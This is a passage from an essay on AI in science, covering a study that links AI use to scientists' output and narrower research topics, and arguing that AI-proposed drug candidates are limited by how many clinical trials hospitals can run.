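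Later evidence fits part of this argument. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* discusses a large study by James Evans and his co-authors, which found that scientists who use AI write more papers, attract more citations and get promoted sooner, but that research using AI covers a narrower range of questions. These are correlations, and scientists in crowded, data-rich fields may be the most likely to adopt AI. Blekhman expects a delay like the one that followed the arrival of office computers, which businesses bought long before productivity figures showed any benefit.

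Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weakest where there is a good way to check results. Forecasters can learn whether a hurricane model works without reading a paper about it, and a large number of bad models would do little harm because they could all be scored overnight. The argument is much stronger for medicine. Suppose hospitals can run 100 Phase II trials for some disease in a decade. At the average success rate, about 29 candidates will pass, whether AI systems propose 200 or 200,000. The extra candidates help only if someone can tell which 100 deserve a trial. If many of the extra candidates are weak but look convincing, fewer than 29 will pass.
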